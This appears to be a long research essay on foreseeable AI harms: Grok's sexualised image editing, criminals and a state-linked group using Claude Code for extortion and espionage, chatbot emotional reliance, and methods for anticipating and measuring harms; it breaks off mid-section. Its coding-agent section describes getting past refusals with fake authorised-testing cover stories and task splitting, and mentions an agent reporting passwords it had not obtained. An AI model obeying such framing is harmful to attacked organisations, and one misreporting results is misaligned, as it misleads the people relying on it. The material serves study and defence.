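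The problem continued in later tests. In its second round of tests, Reuters gave Grok 43 prompts asking for sexualised images, and Grok complied with 29. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests. Fontana and colleagues collected about 2 million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March and analysed 50,041 in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of these, about 3%, a user explicitly asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok provided one. In 57 of the 1,526, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The 3% is not comparable with the CCDH's 65%, which also covered invented people and images that nobody had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise.

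Their work also shows how inaccurate an automatic classifier can be. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed only 58% of them. The CCDH's model was probably more accurate, since swimwear is easier to recognise than an abusive request.

Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so banning a few persistent users might have prevented many of these cases. Blocking the requests was harder because many of them look innocent in isolation. Users often asked for a shorter hem, a different fabric or a new pose, or attached a picture of a costume and asked Grok to transfer it to a woman in another photo. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend safeguards that check the whole conversation, including the pictures.

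In August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "Spicy" setting that could produce nudity. Ten days later, more than four months before the new button appeared, fifteen groups sent American law enforcement officials the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). The groups had tested the setting and found that it was not available for real photos that users uploaded. But they warned that xAI could remove this limit "at any moment", which would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

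The groups correctly predicted the type of harm and what would trigger it, but not where it would happen. They were writing about a separate app, whereas the widespread harm came through a public account on a social network. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation pointed out this difference when he repeated the request in January. He blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company (Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*).

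Former employees also describe warnings inside the companies. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cites two people who said X's safety teams repeatedly told management that its AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities. One person who worked on the image generator had seen "undress" requests since spring 2025 and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. Two people said xAI's safety team had two or three members for most of that year. Some of these people spoke anonymously, and neither company answered the Post's detailed questions. But the requests were publicly known by June, when a post on X about them received more than 27 million views.

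AI Forensics found that plain requests worked, so users did not have to bypass any safeguard. This finding, like most of the evidence, does not fit Musk's statement that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes make Grok do something unexpected. He said the company would fix any such bug at once.

X's published risk assessments show little preparation. European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". The European Commission is still investigating X. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also has a case open, which it narrowed in October to X's duties on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). In July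 the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

The misuse of Grok was foreseeable. Outsiders had described it in writing, users were already doing it in public, and rival companies blocked the same requests. xAI may not have expected the number of images to rise fourteenfold within days, but it could have tested the button on a few photographs of clothed adults before releasing it.

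### Coding agents in extortion and espionage

Coding agents can read files, run commands and act on the results, often for hours with little supervision. Programmers use them to find and fix faults in software. The same abilities help people break into networks, and a security tester with permission may do almost exactly what a criminal does.

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who had used its agent, Claude Code, to steal data and extort money from at least 17 organisations within about a month. The victims were in health care, emergency services, government and religion. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025). The agent drafted the ransom notes and helped to find weak points, get into networks and choose which stolen data would do the most damage if it became public.

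Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that this would once have taken "maybe a team of sophisticated actors" and that one person could now do it with an agent. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes the remark. Anthropic closed the accounts only after the 17 break-ins. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) reports that Anthropic also built a classifier for this kind of activity and added a new detection method.

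Anthropic described a more ambitious operation in November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. China denied this. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as approving the move from looking at a network to attacking it.

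The agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these mistakes an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

Both accounts depend mainly on Anthropic's own records. The company did not name the victims, and some security researchers complained that the November report contained few technical details that defenders could check or use. Anthropic also had reasons to present the story favourably, since it sells the agent and markets it as useful for defence. But a company gains little by inventing a crime that its own product helped to commit, so the basic facts are probably right. The estimate of 80% to 90% is less certain because it depends on how one counts work.

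Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests to attack other people's computers. According to Anthropic, the spies got round this by telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company on a defensive test, and by dividing each attack into small tasks that seemed innocent. The extortionist had also given the agent a cover story about authorised testing.

A hypothetical example shows why splitting a harmful task into separate requests works. Suppose someone asks an agent to list which machines on a network are switched on, then to explain an error message, and later to sort a folder of documents by how confidential they are. A network administrator might ask for all of these in an ordinary week. They are parts of a theft only if the network belongs to someone else, and no single request shows that. A model or filter that judges each message separately will approve them all, and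 it will usually be right because most people who make such requests have honest reasons.

The requests are stronger evidence together than separately. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that attackers make each of these requests five times as often as honest users. One request raises the odds that a user is an attacker to 5 in 100,000, which is far too low to justify blocking anyone. If the requests are independent evidence, eight of them multiply the original odds by 390,625, to about 4 to 1. Real requests are not independent, since an honest administrator who does one of these tasks often does the others, so the true odds would rise more slowly. Even so, a company may be able to detect an operation from a whole account when it could not from any single message.

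An attacker can respond by spreading the tasks over several accounts or even several companies' models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested a version of this. They had a capable model with good safeguards solve the difficult but harmless parts of a task, and gave the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that did not refuse. The combination produced harmful results that neither model would produce alone. The capable model's developer might examine every answer it gave and find nothing harmful.

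The same technique continued to work in 2026. In February, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude over about a month to steal data from Mexican government agencies. Bloomberg's source was the security company Gambit Security, which had found the hacker's conversations with Claude. Claude at first objected to some requests but eventually carried out many of them, after the hacker described the work as a search for security flaws that would earn a reward. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. Some of the Mexican agencies said they had found no evidence of a breach.

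Experts had expected this sort of crime for years. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues predicted that AI would let attackers carry out labour-intensive attacks on many targets at once, because they would no longer need a skilled person for each one. Developers were testing their models for hacking ability well before 2025. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that it had expected these abilities to develop, but that their speed and scale stood out.

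This was a limited surprise about timing. Developers knew what attackers would want and had trained their models to refuse it. They seem to have been less ready for agents that could complete most of a campaign as early as 2025, or for a single criminal to use them this way before any government was known to have tried.

### Emotional reliance on chatbots

Misuse of coding agents usually involves someone who wants to cause harm, whereas people who come to rely on a chatbot for comfort have no such aim. The chatbot may do them good at first, but it could replace the company of other people, confirm false beliefs or respond badly in a crisis.

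Some companies design chatbots to encourage attachment. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained the instructions that xAI gave its companion characters. One tells the bot to "expect the users UNDIVIDED ADORATION" and to act jealous. Another describes a connection that leaves users "wanting more right now". A person who becomes dependent on such a character is therefore using it roughly as designed. At meetings, Musk promoted a new measure of success, "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the bot.

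ChatGPT began as a general assistant, but people increasingly brought it personal problems. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares are about 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people respectively. The groups may overlap, so these figures can't simply be added.

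OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that small differences in definition could change the numbers a lot. The figures also do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. In American surveys, about 5% of adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis. The company can influence how the product responds to them.

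OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of deliberately difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test, with advice from clinicians who agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers. Still, the older score means that a model already in use had failed about half of these conversations.

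The best-known lawsuit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant, and that it discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him end his life. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversations. The parents also allege that OpenAI shortened its safety testing of GPT-4o to release the model before a competitor's product.

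OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the court. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting round its safeguards. It argued that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Lawyers often list every possible defence in such a document, so the phrase may not reflect what the company believes. But whether OpenAI could have foreseen such use is partly a question of fact, and its earlier publications are relevant evidence.

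On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, acknowledging that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and could be "less reliable in long interactions" because parts of the model's safety training might degrade as a conversation continued. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. People who rely on a chatbot emotionally are likely to have such long conversations. The admission is about the product in general and does not establish what happened to Adam.

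Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

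The Raine family has to connect the chatbot to one death, which is difficult when a person had other troubles. The states' central claim, that OpenAI misled the public, depends more on what the company knew and what it told its customers.

Warnings about emotional reliance are almost as old as chatbots. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum later wrote that short contact with the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

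OpenAI described the risk in August 2024 in the *GPT-4o System Card*, its safety report on the model. During early tests, some users had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, and one told it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that people might come to need less human contact, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships, and that it intended to study this further.

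In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly assigned the type of voice and conversation. People who used it more each day also reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less time with others. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The results appeared in March 2025, a month before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests only in October.

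By August 2025, withdrawing a model quickly could itself cause distress. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that month, some users said they had lost a friend, and within days the company gave paying subscribers the old model back. Users' attachment had made even a hosted model harder to change, much as Collingridge would have expected.

OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a risk and begun to study it, but had no standard test for it that could have delayed a release. At 0.15% of users a week, only one or two people in a trial of a thousand might show signs of the problem. The way safeguards weakened in long conversations may have been new to the company, but it could have looked for this once it knew that some people were talking to ChatGPT as a companion.

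## Listing possible harms before release

Someone had listed most of the harms in these cases before they happened. Developers can make such lists in several ways, and the method affects which harms they find. A security team usually starts with a person who wants to do harm, while a safety engineer starts with an accident and works back to its possible causes, which also reveals unintended harms.

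### Threat modelling

In threat modelling, a team writes down who might misuse a system, what they want and how they would get it. Software companies have done this for decades. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the American standards agency, adapts the practice to general-purpose AI models.

NIST advises developers to start listing possible harms before they train the model. The team studies similar existing models to predict what the new one will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles. Each profile names the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model would help with, and the resulting harm. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a government would make different use of a model's skill at finding software flaws. For each profile, the team estimates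 how likely the harm is and how much damage it would do.

The estimate should cover only the marginal risk, meaning the harm the model adds to what people can already do with other tools. Suppose a company plans an assistant that writes business emails, and one profile describes a gang that sends fake invoices. Without the assistant, the gang sends 200 convincing invoices a month. If 1% of recipients pay an average of $10,000, it steals $20,000. With the assistant, it can send 2,000, which would bring in $200,000 at the same success rate. But the gang also needs bank accounts to receive the money, and if it can arrange only enough for five payments a month, it steals $50,000. The assistant has then added $30,000 a month, far less than the $180,000 the company would estimate from testing only the assistant's writing.

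Breaking the crime into tasks also shows where somebody else could stop it. In this example, banks could do more than the developer by making such accounts harder to open.

NIST admits that a developer may not have the expertise to judge a specialised threat. The draft also covers only deliberate misuse, so its threat profiles leave out people who mean no harm, such as a lonely person who comes to depend on a chatbot. Within that scope, however, it identified intimate images made without consent as a current harm almost a year before Grok's image editing spread them across X.

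### Hazard analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for complex systems such as aircraft. It treats accidents as failures of control. A system can do harm even when every part works as intended, because one part may give a command that is unsafe in the circumstances. For example, reversing an aircraft's engines helps slow it on the runway but can be fatal in the air.

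Suppose that a company wants to give its chat assistant long-term memory. The analysis has four steps.

The team first decides which losses it wants to prevent, such as a user's secret reaching someone else or a user coming to harm by following bad advice. It then describes the hazards, which are the states of the system that could lead to those losses. In this example, the hazards might be that the assistant reveals private information to the wrong person or relies on information that is false or out of date.

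Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of which people and components give commands to which others, and what information comes back. The user sends messages and can view or delete saved notes. The model can save, change or delete notes and use them in replies. The diagram also shows what information the model lacks. For instance, the model receives the identity of the logged-in account, but not of the person typing.

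In the third step, the team asks how each command could become unsafe. STPA has four standard possibilities, and the table applies them to two of the commands.

| How a command can be unsafe | Saving a note | Using a note in a reply |
|---|---|---|
| The system does not give it when needed | A user mentions a severe nut allergy and the assistant does not save it | The assistant suggests a recipe without checking the saved allergy |
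| The system gives it when it should not | The assistant reads a web page and saves an instruction hidden there as the user's own wish | The assistant mentions a user's plans for divorce while the user's husband is at the keyboard |
| The timing or order is wrong | The assistant saves a medical result before the user corrects a typing error | The assistant warns about the allergy after the user has started to cook |
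| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant saves the name of a medicine but cuts off the maximum dose | The assistant goes on encouraging a diet after the user has described an eating disorder |

In the last step, the team works out why each of these might happen. In the divorce case, the memory stored the note and the model found it, both correctly. The fault is the assumption that only one person uses each account. The team can turn this into a requirement, for example that the assistant never brings up relationships or health unless the user has raised the subject in the current conversation. It can then test the requirement by having two people share an account, with the model's memory included because the problem cannot appear without it.

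STPA is thorough only about what the team includes in its diagram. If the team draws a single user instead of a household, the analysis leaves out the husband. The method also works better for commands than for conversation. An engine has a limited number of commands, but "answer the user" covers everything a model can write, and the four questions do little to narrow that down. STPA is therefore probably most useful for memory, tools and permissions, which operators most often add after release. When the company later connects a calendar, the team can add it to the diagram and examine the new commands and any old ones that the calendar makes riskier.

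### Red teaming in practice

Threat modelling and STPA produce lists of possible harms, and red teams test whether some of those harms can actually happen. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the assessment of a given misuse into three stages: whether a system can be used that way at all, how well it performs, and whether people actually use it that way. Red teaming mainly addresses the first stage.

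NIST recommends giving the team a definite goal, a measure of success, and at least as much information about the system as an attacker would have. Some goals are too dangerous or unethical to pursue for real, so the team needs a substitute task. NIST advises choosing one at least as easy as the real misuse. If the team fails at that task, an attacker will probably fail at the real misuse, whereas failure at a harder task would show very little. An attacker may also have more time than the team. The developer can partly make up for this by dividing the task into smaller pieces or giving the team extra access to the model.

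A company's own staff know the model best, but Goldstein and Sastry warn that when they do the testing, they may lack knowledge of the threat, fall into groupthink or play down risks because they think the company wants to release the model. Outside contractors bring wider expertise, but they often have to sign agreements that could discourage them from discussing their findings publicly. A third party, such as a government institute, could choose the testers and oversee the work. Sastry worked at OpenAI when the paper appeared, so its remarks about pressure inside companies come partly from an insider.

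Red teams also have no clear stopping point, because a better prompt or a new tool may reveal an ability they missed. Goldstein and Sastry mention a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to a request improved a model's performance. One partial solution is to train a copy of the model for the dangerous task. If that copy fails, the original is unlikely to succeed by default. Developers can also treat a near success as a success, which leaves a safety margin for later improvements. Testers can have other AI models write attacks too, which is cheap and helps with repetitive searches.

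Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge a more basic limit of red teaming, which is that somebody must first choose which misuse to test for. To choose, they suggest asking experts, studying past incidents, reviewing published lists of risks and looking at what worries policymakers. A red team testing whether an assistant will help with fraud will not usually notice that the assistant is making someone lonelier.

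Identifying a harm does not ensure that safeguards will prevent it. Terrorism has been on developers' lists for years. Yet in October 2026, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models failed a safety test by the group Tech Against Terrorism. According to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported in November that its investigators had obtained viable attack plans from each of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok by prompting them.

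### Lists written with language models

A small team soon runs out of possible harms to list, and language models can suggest more. AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), which Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, starts with a planned use, such as an AI system that screens job applicants. For every pairing of a common fault with a group of people the system might affect, it generates a short vignette that leaves out the resulting harm. One might describe a system that wrongly rejects a qualified applicant. Crowd workers and a language model then fill in the harm.

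Buçinca and colleagues collected 4,113 harms for five planned uses, more than 800 for each. People and the model together produced a more varied list than either did alone. The researchers also interviewed nine professionals who work on responsible AI, who found harms and affected groups they thought they would have missed. The interviewees also pointed out that the tool could replace the difficulty of imagining harms with a heavy load of reviewing them. Someone would still have to choose which of the harms to act on.

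Farsight, by Zijie Wang and colleagues (2024), works inside the software where people write prompts for a new AI application and helps them list the application's possible harms. It converts the prompt and news reports of AI incidents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then shows the reports closest to the prompt. A language model also suggests how people might use the application, who might be affected and how they might be harmed, and the developer can edit these suggestions.

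Wang and colleagues designed the tool with ten people who build AI prototypes and tested it on 42. Afterwards the participants were better at identifying harms without the tool, and they rated it as more useful than existing resources. They also reported thinking more about end users and about harms beyond the immediate ones. The improvement without the tool is encouraging, because developers who merely accept suggestions could forget them by the next project. However, the study measured which harms people thought of and did not follow their products into use.

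Two products can look alike on paper and fail in different ways. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, tried to predict which past incidents are informative about a new product. They collected 2,034 incidents and 10,443 AI products. GPT-4o described each one by eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. RiskLens then gives each pair of product and incident a relevance score:

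score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text·s + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 otherwise. The number s measures how similar the two descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. GPT-4o rated 50,000 pairs for relevance, and the weights β came from training on 40,000 of them. Technology type had the largest weight among the features, 1.178, so a match there multiplies the odds, score/(1 − score), by about 3.2. A match in how people interact with the product, such as by voice or text, multiplies the odds by 1.6.

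For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens recommended an incident in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that only compared the texts returned a case in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous physical challenge. Across 50 products that were not in the training data, GPT-4o picked the RiskLens recommendation in 212 of 246 comparisons (86%). For products from the following twenty months, it picked the RiskLens recommendation in 128 of 150 (85%).

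GPT-4o both rated the training pairs and judged the results, so RiskLens may partly have learned GPT-4o's preferences. Tang and colleagues checked 50 comparisons by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. This makes the problem less worrying, although the raters were two of the paper's authors.

In the user study, 21 graduate students and researchers familiar with AI drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, then revised it after exploring RiskLens's recommendations. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 of the study's measures, including completeness, clarity and confidence. One participant said that the incident reports had replaced a gut feeling and "made my decision feel more defensible". Participants reported less improvement in how they set priorities than in the range of risks they considered.

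These results are hard to interpret. The study had no control group, and people who spend another hour thinking about risk will probably feel their plan has improved no matter which tool they use. Nobody else graded the plans. More confidence could even be harmful if a plan still missed the main danger.

The participants' complaints may be more valuable than their ratings. Participants wanted to know whether an incident had hurt children or other vulnerable people, which country's law applied, and what safeguards were already in place. Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on such comments and retrained the system, which then won 91% of its comparisons, up from 86%. But they had also given the judge new criteria drawn from the same comments, so the increase does not show that the recommendations improved by that much.

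The product data also show how quickly such a tool can become outdated. GPT-4o classed 1% of the products from May 2023 to October 2024 as autonomous agents, compared with 18% of those added later. It had to put every product into one of the existing categories, so, as Tang and colleagues note, its always finding one doesn't show that the categories fit.

### Scenarios and probabilities

A tool that searches past incidents can't find a harm that has never happened. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) discuss what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can occur. They sort possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. They aim to move events from the third group to the second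 before the events happen.

Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting a method from terrorism insurance to AI. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program gives insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack and asks how much they would lose. For AI, an agency would write a detailed story about a catastrophe. Underwriters, the people who price insurance, would estimate how often such an event might occur and what it would cost. The agency would combine their estimates with figures for real events, publish the result and repeat the process with a new story.

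In the simplest model, catastrophes of a given kind arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, each with an average loss of ξ, so the expected loss is λξ a year. For example, if underwriters think that an event will happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion, λ is 0.005 and the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who writes no scenarios has only a probability π of thinking of the event, so that analyst's estimate is on average too low by (1 − π)λξ. If π is 0.25, the estimate leaves out an average of $150 million of the $200 million.

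Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the stories and another to estimate how likely they are. Psychologists have found that vivid details make a story seem more likely, although adding details can only make it less likely. If a story needs five things to happen and each has a 50% chance given the ones before, the whole story has about a 3% chance. Someone who has just spent a month making the story convincing will have trouble seeing how unlikely it is. The details are still useful because they show where a different decision would have prevented the disaster.

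This argument is mathematical, and it does not show that real underwriters could price such stories well. The model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they all overestimated the danger, more rounds would not necessarily help, though Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process would restrain excessive pessimism. There is also no disaster to compare the estimates with, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that people who have imagined many catastrophes might become too confident that few remain. Even so, the exercise would require underwriters to state and defend a number, which most lists of harms do not. In August 2026, Carpenter urged the US government in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* to run such an exercise for the most severe AI risks.

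In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that a project has already failed and asks what caused it, which can make people more willing to voice doubts. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published at Harvard in October 2026, applies this method to an attack that uses AI. It examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute, outlines two hypothetical scenarios, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may occur.

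A prediction is falsifiable only if people can agree on what would count as the event. Stephen Casper, one of the paper's authors, defined a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, as Pazzanese (2026) reports in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. Some laws on advanced AI use the same thresholds. Casper also thought the attacker would probably use either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards.

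That last forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because after an attack with a closed model most people would conclude that its safeguards had been poor. Predicting one of the two types would be more informative. The predictions also concern a single event, so nobody can score them until it happens, and it may never happen if the warnings work. Casper hopes that the paper will help prevent an attack or, failing that, make the discussion afterwards better informed.

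### How the predictions for GPT-2 and GPT-3 turned out

OpenAI's early language models are a rare case where a developer's fears can be compared with later events. When the company announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the largest version because of concerns about misuse and listed four possible kinds: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam and phishing. In November it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

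Those nine months are a weak test of the list. GPT-2 wrote unreliable text, and for most of that time the public had only the smaller versions. Anyone could run those versions privately, so OpenAI could not directly see how people used them.

OpenAI could see much more of how people used GPT-3, which it offered through its own servers from June 2020. According to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company had prepared mainly for risks that it and outside researchers expected, such as misleading political content. It then stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these purposes, and others were more common than it had expected. Its examples are spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

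The 2019 list included spam, the category that covers the medical advertisements, but OpenAI gave spam less weight than propaganda when it wrote its rules and built its systems for detecting misuse. The list did not cover racist role-play. It included abusive posts, on the assumption that people would want to publish what the model wrote, but not racist stories that people wrote with the model simply because they enjoyed it. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse for which it had no clear policy.

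OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time because people in earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study of longer outputs found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short texts that make misleading content seem popular might be the greater risk. The study counted violations of every kind, so it does not prove that the limits were useless against propaganda in particular. But the reasoning behind them was weak from the start, since users could request a long article in several parts.

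The 2019 list was right that people would use language models for propaganda, but it was too early. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations, linked to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli company, that used its models. The operations produced short comments as well as longer articles, which fits the company's revised view. The first operations that OpenAI described did less damage than people had feared, and the company found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased their audience.

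Even this comparison overrepresents misuses that are easy to detect. Propagandists try to avoid notice, while an advertiser who sends thousands of nearly identical messages is easy to spot. Goldstein and Sastry point out that anyone who studies secret behaviour sees a biased sample of it. People may have used GPT-3 to produce more propaganda than OpenAI found.

### Whether lists reflect their authors' fears

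Critics object that a list of harms reflects what its writers fear more than what users will do. OpenAI's experience supports this objection. The company had studied influence operations for years and based its first defences on that work.

The study of terrorism has a similar dispute. Casper told Pazzanese that companies and government institutes worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argues that many of the anticipated threats are worst cases that nobody has demonstrated, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as unconventional ones. Former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told Juelich that they had begun using AI years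 ago. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer pre-mortem, says the group uses it in combat and in its daily operations. Her interviews are evidence that terrorists already use AI and that ordinary uses come first.

Focusing on the worst cases can still be reasonable. A biological attack could kill so many people that even a small chance of one deserves a great deal of attention. But the worst harm is not necessarily the most likely, and safeguards against it may not prevent more common harms.

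One reply to the objection is to ask more kinds of people. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, argue that experts may narrow the range of harms discussed, and that laypeople can notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. They gave participants and a language model short stories about biased AI systems in hiring and medical diagnosis, and asked which harms might follow. The answers depended on the setting and the role of the person affected, so a single general list would probably serve neither field well. Together with the results for AHA!, this is fair evidence that varied participants produce more varied lists. Neither study shows that the additional harms later occurred.

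Another reply is to rely on past incidents, since nobody has to imagine harms that have already happened. But reporters and volunteers decide which incidents to record, and their own fears may influence what they choose. A gradual harm, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may involve no single event to report. RiskLens and Farsight seem most useful for keeping a new company from repeating another company's mistake, which would have been enough to prevent several of the cases in this field.

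Forecasters can also score their predictions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) about future harms from AI, including major harmful events and losses from cybercrime. A common measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 70% chance scores 0.09 and someone who gave it 20% scores 0.64. Scores over many questions show whose forecasts deserve attention. Scoring can correct how much weight people give to a harm, which was OpenAI's problem with spam, but it cannot reveal a harm that nobody asked about.

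NIST suggests a simpler check: comparing earlier risk assessments with what similar models later did. A developer could save its list on the day of release and count, a year later, how many of the reported harms were on it. The count would need strict rules, because an entry such as "misinformation" would match almost anything. The developer should also record how high it ranked each harm and what it did about it. A simple count ignores both, so it would give OpenAI's 2019 list full credit for medical spam.

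## Estimating rare failures from small tests

Developers can measure common failures with a small test, but a rare failure may never appear in testing and still happen every day after release. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests with no failures, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 3 million failures in a billion requests.

### What a test without failures can show

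If every request fails with probability p, the chance that n independent requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When the failure rate is high, this chance is so small that a perfect result practically rules the rate out. The usual cut-off is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is an upper limit. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, and the test cannot tell which.

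The same formula gives the test size needed to observe a rare failure. If a chatbot confuses two drugs once in 20,000 questions, a test would need about 60,000 questions for a 95% chance that the mistake occurs at least once.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight public test sets, the largest with 2,100 items. One of them, the widely used AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on 1% of such requests has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a perfect score is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. But a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would get a perfect score 95% of the time.

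The formula also assumes that the test results are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them well will probably handle the others too. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the effective number of prompts is the actual number divided by 3.4. A thousand prompts would then give as much information as about 290 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to roughly 1%.

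Published results often leave out information needed for this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may not be an exact zero if the developer gives neither the number of tests nor the rounding. Developers also count differently. One OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted 30 times.

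### Risk across many requests

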